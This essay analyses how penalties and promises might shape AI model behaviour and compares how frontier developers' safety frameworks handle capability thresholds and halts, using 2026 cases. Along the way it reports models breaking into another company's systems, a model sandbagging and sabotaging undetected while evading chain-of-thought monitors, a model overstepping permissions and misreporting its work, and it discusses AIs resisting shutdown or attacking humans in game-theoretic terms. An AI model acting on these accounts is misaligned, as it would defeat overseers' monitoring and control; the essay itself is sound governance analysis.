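The arithmetic of deterrence can look the same for a model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of deterrence to systems in which a model may benefit from giving a persuasive but wrong answer or hiding its uncertainty. Suppose cheating earns 10 points in training, and a checker catches it 2% of the time and deducts 1,000 points. Cheating then scores −10 on average, so training will tend to discourage it if honest work scores zero or more. The threat is credible because deducting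 points is almost no burden on the developer and the program does it whenever the checker catches cheating.

A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects a penalty may behave just like a well-trained one until detection becomes unlikely, and would then cheat. Training that worked as intended would have removed the inclination to cheat, although training can fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Withdrawing a model prevents further harm even without deterrence, because a model that nobody is running can't do any. A developer's threat to withdraw a dangerous model can therefore be worth carrying out even if it would never change any model's behavior.

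### A promise not to delete

Anthropic has largely given up deletion, which looks like the most severe penalty available. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record any preferences they express about future models, though it did not promise to act on these preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic published a pilot support page in response.

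Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company also hopes to make past models publicly available again. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, published on thezvi, described these steps as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

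One purpose of the commitment is to give models less reason to resist being replaced. It makes no exception for models that misbehave, so Anthropic can't punish a covered model by deleting it. Promising to preserve only well-behaved models would have widened the gap in treatment between good and bad behavior that marginal deterrence requires, but it would also have given misbehaving models more reason to hide what they had done. The commitment still allows Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model, and it doesn't cover models that never reach release or significant internal use.

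The promise is easier to believe than a threat to halt, because storing weights is cheap. Anthropic calls it a "small and low-cost first step". But a breach would be hard to detect, since neither the public nor a retired model can inspect the company's storage.

### Making promises to AI systems credible

Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans can credibly promise not to shut AIs down. In their model of a conflict between humans and a capable AI with different goals, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutdown and retraining. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first:

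| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In the game's first version, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. A legal right not to be shut down would help a little. In a second version, humans can still make the AI work for them, but the right raises the AI's payoff from obeying to 1,500, above the 1,000 it gets from fighting. The margin is small, so slightly different payoffs could bring the conflict back. Humans also can't guarantee that they will keep honoring the right as AIs become more capable.

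Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A court could enforce many small exchanges, such as computing power in return for medical research, but not a single agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. In the table, attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000 more than peace does, so peace becomes the better choice once future trade is worth more than 2,000. This holds only if the other side is also peaceful, because an AI that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back.

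A company could make more modest promises without a change in the law. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden makes three proposals:

- Developers should not deceive AIs about deals, for instance by offering a fake payment to a model that reveals its real goals.
- They should choose a special string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present.
- They should compensate AIs that suffer harm as a result of helping people, and save the weights so that they can do this later.

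Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. The company would reserve special tags for honest statements, strip those tags from users' messages, log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter. But it would state only a general intention to provide compensation, and the draft doesn't specify how the company could change the policy. A model would have good reason to ask about both, since no law prevents people from defrauding an AI and it would have no legal recourse.

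### How threats can backfire

A model can avoid a penalty by behaving well or by becoming harder to catch. If concealment cuts the chance of detection from 2% to 0.5%, the expected penalty in the first example falls from 20 to 5, which is again less than the model gains by cheating. For this reason, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* warns against giving AI systems a strong drive for self-preservation to make penalties effective. Such a system might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

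Announcing a weak penalty can also make an offense seem acceptable as long as one pays the penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this on twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions simply stated the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B. The other five still complied every time. This suggests that some models treat a rule as negotiable once they know the price of breaking it. However, the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a threat against itself.

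Weaker evidence comes from simulated groups of AI agents that could pay to punish one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that contributions to the group fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. The punishment may have caused the decline or been a response to it.

A sophisticated model might ignore all threats so that nobody gains by threatening it. The developer would then have to carry out a penalty that also hurts the developer, or show that it had been bluffing. If models have interests that matter morally, threats to harm them should have at least the limits that people expect of criminal punishment, such as proportion to the offense.

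The best reply is that models with their own goals will respond to incentives, whether or not anyone designs those incentives. Arbel and colleagues argue that such models will sometimes find harmful behavior useful, and that people can't supervise every decision a model makes. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, and a court could order it to pay damages, which would take away resources the AIs needed for their goals. Damages can also rise with the harm, which preserves marginal deterrence, and collecting them costs much less than shutting down a valuable model.

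Withholding a reward could be a similarly mild penalty. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs to prefer, say, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Even if such an AI had bad goals, it might choose a modest payment it would probably receive over a small chance of successful rebellion. Stopping the payment after misbehavior would save the developer money, so the model could easily believe that threat. The model would have more reason to doubt that the developer would keep paying it for good behavior.

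## What do the companies' safety frameworks oblige them to do?

Developers wrote their safety frameworks mainly for people to read, rather than AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have each published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready as a feature that such policies share. OpenAI still makes that commitment, but Anthropic now mostly promises to publish its reasoning.

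### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI's current framework is the second version, from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI promised a rewrite meant to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Much of the existing text dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. At the end of September the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2025 text appears to remain in force.

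Before deploying any model that might plausibly reach a new threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. The scores don't bind the group, which makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

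Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI must secure such a model against theft while developing it and have safeguards against misuse before deploying it. A model has Critical capability if it introduces an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

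For a High model, staff write a second report on how the harm could occur, which safeguards block each route, how well they work and what risk remains. The advisory group then recommends deployment, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger ones. It judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't quantify that standard, for example by stating how long a team of expert attackers must fail to get past them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify a level of assurance. That criticism of the standard is fair, but the rule on timing does constrain OpenAI somewhat, because the company has promised to publish information about the safeguards on any major release above the High threshold, and outsiders would notice if it published none.

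At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework lists the security controls required for High models but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI had not updated the framework by then. The framework therefore clearly required a halt that day, but did not make clear which safeguards and controls would be enough to end it.

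The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the executive who would have to order an expensive halt can also rewrite the rule that requires it, unless the board intervenes.

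### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
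- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which outsiders would find much harder to confirm.

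The clause is defensible when anyone can already download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, because OpenAI's restrictions would then annoy its customers and prevent little harm. But the conditions are weakest when the rival is most reckless, because it is easy to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet with every dangerous release, because each new one adds less to the total risk. Several companies could relax their safeguards in turn, each correctly judging that its own contribution to the risk was small.

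The clause doesn't mention halts, but it could shorten one. A halt at the Critical level lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and safeguards that meet a lower standard are quicker to specify.

The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is the most useful of the three conditions, because it lets outsiders know when to start asking questions. However, OpenAI may be able to consider rivals' conduct without triggering this duty. Whenever the advisory group assesses a model's safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what comparable models from other companies already make possible. A rival's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI more likely to release a model, even if its requirements haven't formally changed.

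OpenAI also has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework defines its highest cybersecurity tier in almost the same words as Critical, but the consequences are milder. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it will approve continued development only if the risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't mention a halt, which OpenAI explicitly promises only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

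### What Anthropic promises and what it only recommends

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its central table lists four thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each, and what it recommends for every frontier developer. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

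The thresholds in Anthropic's table concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. None concerns cyberattacks. A finding like the one that led OpenAI to stop part of its training in August would not, by itself, cross any of them.

The threshold for automated research is the most carefully defined. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, the gain at double speed would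 be 81-fold (9 × 9).

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is similar. A model crosses it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's test requires a smaller acceleration, but the company must also judge what caused it. A company that wanted to avoid finding that the threshold had been crossed could credit the extra speed to new staff or more computing power.

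Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the findings after an outside review. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, namely that developers be able to argue strongly that nobody, including the company's own chief executive and attackers backed by leading states, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

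Most of Anthropic's firm promises concern procedure. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than those it has already analyzed publicly, it will publish a separate analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees will see the unredacted reports. About once a year, an outside party will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Outsiders can check several of these promises by date, which they can't do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

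Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this through its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. A goal with a deadline and a defined comparison is unusually easy to follow, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

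Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development or deployment as a result. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

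The table contains no threshold at which Anthropic must halt regardless of what its rivals do. In May 2025, Anthropic presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the current text, some commitments depend on rivals, and in other cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. An April revision made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic 2026, version history). Every company already has that freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders no new reason to expect a pause.

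### Biological weapons in five frameworks

Biological weapons are the easiest danger to compare because all five companies address them. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks discussed here date from 2025, and later revisions may differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic start from nearly the same threshold. OpenAI's High threshold is a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is a model that gives significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Both companies respond to such models with security controls and safeguards on use. Anthropic's safeguards include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, with exemptions for trusted users.

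The two companies' obligations differ at the next level. For OpenAI, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt. Anthropic's equivalent is a model that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists for a well-funded team, where the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic will then extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

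Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, which should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. It doesn't promise to reach that level itself. So OpenAI has promised to stop work in response to broadly the same danger for which Anthropic has promised to carry on with wider protections and warn the government.

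Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets a threshold for models that give people with low or medium resources enough help to add substantially to the expected harm. If a model reaches it, the company can release the model only after an internal body accepts a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Meta's framework of February 2025 describes catastrophic scenarios and bases Meta's response on how much a model would contribute to them. If a model would significantly help someone carry out such a scenario without making it possible, Meta will not release it. If the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta will stop development. The word "uniquely" could serve as another clause on rivals, since a model that only matches one already on the market arguably enables nothing new.

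xAI's framework of August 2025 is the only one of the five with a simple number. Before deployment, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, which include requests about biological weapons. Two strangers with the same test results would agree on whether a model had passed. Unfortunately, the number measures how often the model refuses, not how dangerous its answers are. At a rate of 5%, and if each attempt were independent, a persistent user would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within fourteen attempts.

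### The frameworks against the five tests

The table compares the texts on the five features that decide how much a commitment can achieve.

| Framework | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Described abilities, judged on all the evidence | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: halt development | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Company leadership, unless the board reverses it | Test results and safeguards for major releases, with redactions |
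| Anthropic, July 2026 | Described abilities, plus a measure of research speed | Maintain protections, pursue goals, report risks; no unconditional halt | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, normally | Board, after consulting the trust | Regular risk reports and a yearly outside check of procedures |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Described abilities, with earlier warning levels | Accepted safety case before release | Internal governance bodies | The company | Reports on individual models |
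| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic scenarios that the model would help or enable | High: no release. Critical: stop development | A leadership team | The company | Model documentation and research papers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Share of restricted requests that the model answers | Keep the share below 1 in 20 before deployment | Staff responsible for each risk | The company | What the company chooses to publish |

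Two of the five frameworks, OpenAI's and Meta's, list a halt to development as a required action whatever rivals promise. All five let the company change its rules without outside consent. Anthropic's comes closest to an exception, because its board must approve each change, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust only has to be consulted.

Anthropic has used this freedom often, putting five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. For instance, a version in late April gave the trust authority to request outside reviews of the risk reports. Other changes affected the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new wording for two of the four thresholds, automated research and new biological and chemical weapons, among the changes since the previous report.

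The company publishes each new version with a record of what changed, but it need not do so before the day the change takes effect. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material update to its legal framework to publish the change and its justification. Neither arrangement provides the advance notice that would stop a company from rewriting a threshold just as a model approached it.

### Why the companies leave room for judgment

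Both companies argue that the tests are too unreliable to settle the matter alone. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to elicit its abilities. A fixed score can also become unreliable as a trigger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, in which case a framework trigger tied to that score would partly measure memory. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws.

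Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It determined that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had also found precise rules hard to follow. In a review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, it reported that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for, and it conceded that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. That conclusion is reasonable for the safety margin, which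 nobody knew how to measure, but less persuasive for the deadline, which Anthropic could have kept while reporting the three-day delay as a minor breach.

Competition is the other main reason. Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone would give up the lead to less careful rivals and lose the ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in February 2025 that security measures are worth much less if only one company adopts them. Better tests would not resolve this concern, because a company could be certain that its model was dangerous and still conclude that stopping alone would make matters worse.

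A company can, however, act on uncertain evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company's legal framework says it has treated doubtful cases as crossed thresholds out of caution, but does not require it to do so. If it did, an inconclusive test would trigger the response instead of giving the company an excuse to delay it.

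Someone other than the developer can also be given the job of interpreting flexible wording. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

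## When a threshold was reached, did the promised action follow?

So far, when a model has come close to a threshold, its developer, rather than a third party, has judged whether the model crossed it, chosen the response and written the public account of both. This has happened several times since early 2025, but only one case, OpenAI's Astra, involved a promise to halt development.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025

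In February 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

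Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). After releasing Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model those protections even if tests had not yet shown that it needed them.

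That model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. It did clearly better than Sonnet on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic had not determined whether it crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the new measures as a precaution. However, Anthropic's announcement said the policy also required the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Since Anthropic admitted that it could not rule out the need for that standard, the policy seems to have obliged it to act even on an inconclusive test.

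In response, Anthropic installed programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, at first only for biological weapons, and added more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anthropic described the extra computing for the screening as "moderate" but did not publish its cost in money.

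Anthropic released Opus 4 about three months after Sonnet, and the upgrade caused no known halt. The company had done most of the work before it had to keep its promise, so doing so in May was easy. Had it waited for proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, it would have had to choose between releasing a finished model without adequate safeguards and delaying it for several months.

Anthropic had also made the promise a little easier to keep. On 14 May, about a week before the launch, it amended the footnote that defined which thieves the security standard had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have met the old wording in time. If it could not, it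 backed down on that part of the standard by rewriting it.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it later dropped that promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force when Opus 4 launched named capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic didn't mention the removal in the main version history, but did discuss it in a marked-up document linked from the same page. A reader who relied on the 2023 text would have expected the tests to exist before Opus 4 launched.

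### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI recalled a year later that in June 2025 it had described how it was preparing for models approaching its High threshold for biology. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. This was also a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. OpenAI launched the agent with added protections, as the framework required, but the rating does not seem to have led to a halt or a delayed release. The cost of the protections is not public.

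OpenAI went through the same process for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it first deployed a model it treated as High in that area. It reports that it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with every launch since.

Companies can meet the requirements of a High rating fairly easily. They can release the model with safeguards, which most customers seldom encounter because they never ask about pathogens or software exploits. These ratings therefore give good evidence that companies will add protections to a model they are about to sell, but little evidence about what they would do if they had to stop.

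### The threshold that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross

Anthropic also set a threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult".

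Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, to avoid relying solely on its own subjective assessments. It therefore did much of what the threshold would have required while denying that the threshold applied.

This was a sensible way to handle a trigger that nobody could measure well. People can agree that one model is clearly more capable than another much more easily than they can agree that it could replace a junior researcher. But the response was a document, which a company can easily publish even when it isn't strictly required to. Acting on a doubtful threshold would be much harder if the response were a halt. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold, so the threshold never applied in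 that form to a later model.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI's framework did call for a halt at the Critical level, and in August 2026 the company had to decide what that meant for a real model. The main events, most of them known from OpenAI's own posts, were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stops some research work |
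| Early August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the company is slowing its research to improve security |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses internal work with the model that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run is still on hold |
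| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The release came 27 days after the first announcement. On 7 August OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, and acting on that suspicion was more cautious than waiting for proof. But by the time OpenAI had proof, the largest run had been going again for four days, and the post that reported the proof also announced that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders therefore never saw a period in which OpenAI agreed that Astra was Critical and was still waiting for safeguards.

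The halt was also partial. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. Some training of Astra itself continued where it met the new security requirements, although OpenAI wrote on 18 August that "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting. A reader who took "halt further development" literally would have expected all of it to stop. OpenAI could answer that the rating was still provisional, and that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

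OpenAI has not said how much the episode cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delay to training. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). These figures don't suggest a loss near the $1 billion of the imaginary 60-day halt. Existing products stayed on sale throughout, and the main pause lasted two weeks.

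The money and time did bring improvements. In tests with requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the July break-in, OpenAI also built a test that gave a model very hard tasks and the chance to try to compromise the security systems around it instead. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that this would also delay some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws.

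Astra was harder to monitor than Sol in one respect. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed at the launch that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that Astra was less inclined than Sol to break security rules in the first place, which may be a good reason to release it. But the framework listed no controls for a Critical model, so a weakness in one of the main safeguards could not count as failing a written requirement.

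### The framework or the break-in?

In a post on 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September it wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems. A week later, Fortune (2026) likewise attributed the pause to the break-in, and attributed further security restrictions to the evidence about Astra.

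The dates support this second account. The post of 18 August describes the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. The company was certainly slowing down already. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told the conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The scope of the pause also fits this account, since it covered OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, whereas the framework's rule applies to the model that crosses the threshold.

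The framework probably led OpenAI to adopt the measures aimed specifically at Astra. From 7 August OpenAI required its strictest security for work with the model, paused any work that fell short, and extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. It also delayed the model's release. Axios reported at the time that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The named threshold also gave OpenAI something definite to announce, and it did so within a day of reaching its conclusion.

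So the break-in seems to have stopped most of the training, and the framework added restrictions on one model. Acting on the finding about Astra took less extra work and disruption than it normally would have, because the break-in had already left some runs idle and engineers rebuilding the security of the research systems. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have stopped a large run because of its framework alone.

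OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when the models broke into a real company, so they had not triggered the rule that requires a halt. Astra, the first model to get that rating, had no part in the break-in. The threshold is based on what a model can do in the hardest cases, but the break-in depended just as much on what the models were inclined to do and how well OpenAI had contained them.

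### Holds that no written trigger required

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, although its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and so didn't require this. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a coalition of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, compared this with OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to withhold GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full that November. Romero argued that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it didn't know what the model could do, while Anthropic withheld Mythos because it knew what the model could do.

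Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Amodei says the company had held the model back for four months and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). That would be a far greater sacrifice than OpenAI's two weeks. But R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision too. Anthropic had just stopped customers from using their subscriptions with certain outside tools, and its chat service had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. If Anthropic could not have served a large new model to everyone, it gave up less by withholding it.

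OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It had planned to release the model in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In tests, the model went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without permission, and misled them more often than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

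Neither failing falls under the three kinds of ability that OpenAI's framework tracks, so the company had set this bar elsewhere. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back. It expected to reuse the model's base for further training and for later models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). An assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company that cared only about customers might have held it back too.

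After disclosing three break-ins in July, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house ones. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 1 September, while some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. The transfers had begun in April, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), so they were not purely a response to the incidents.

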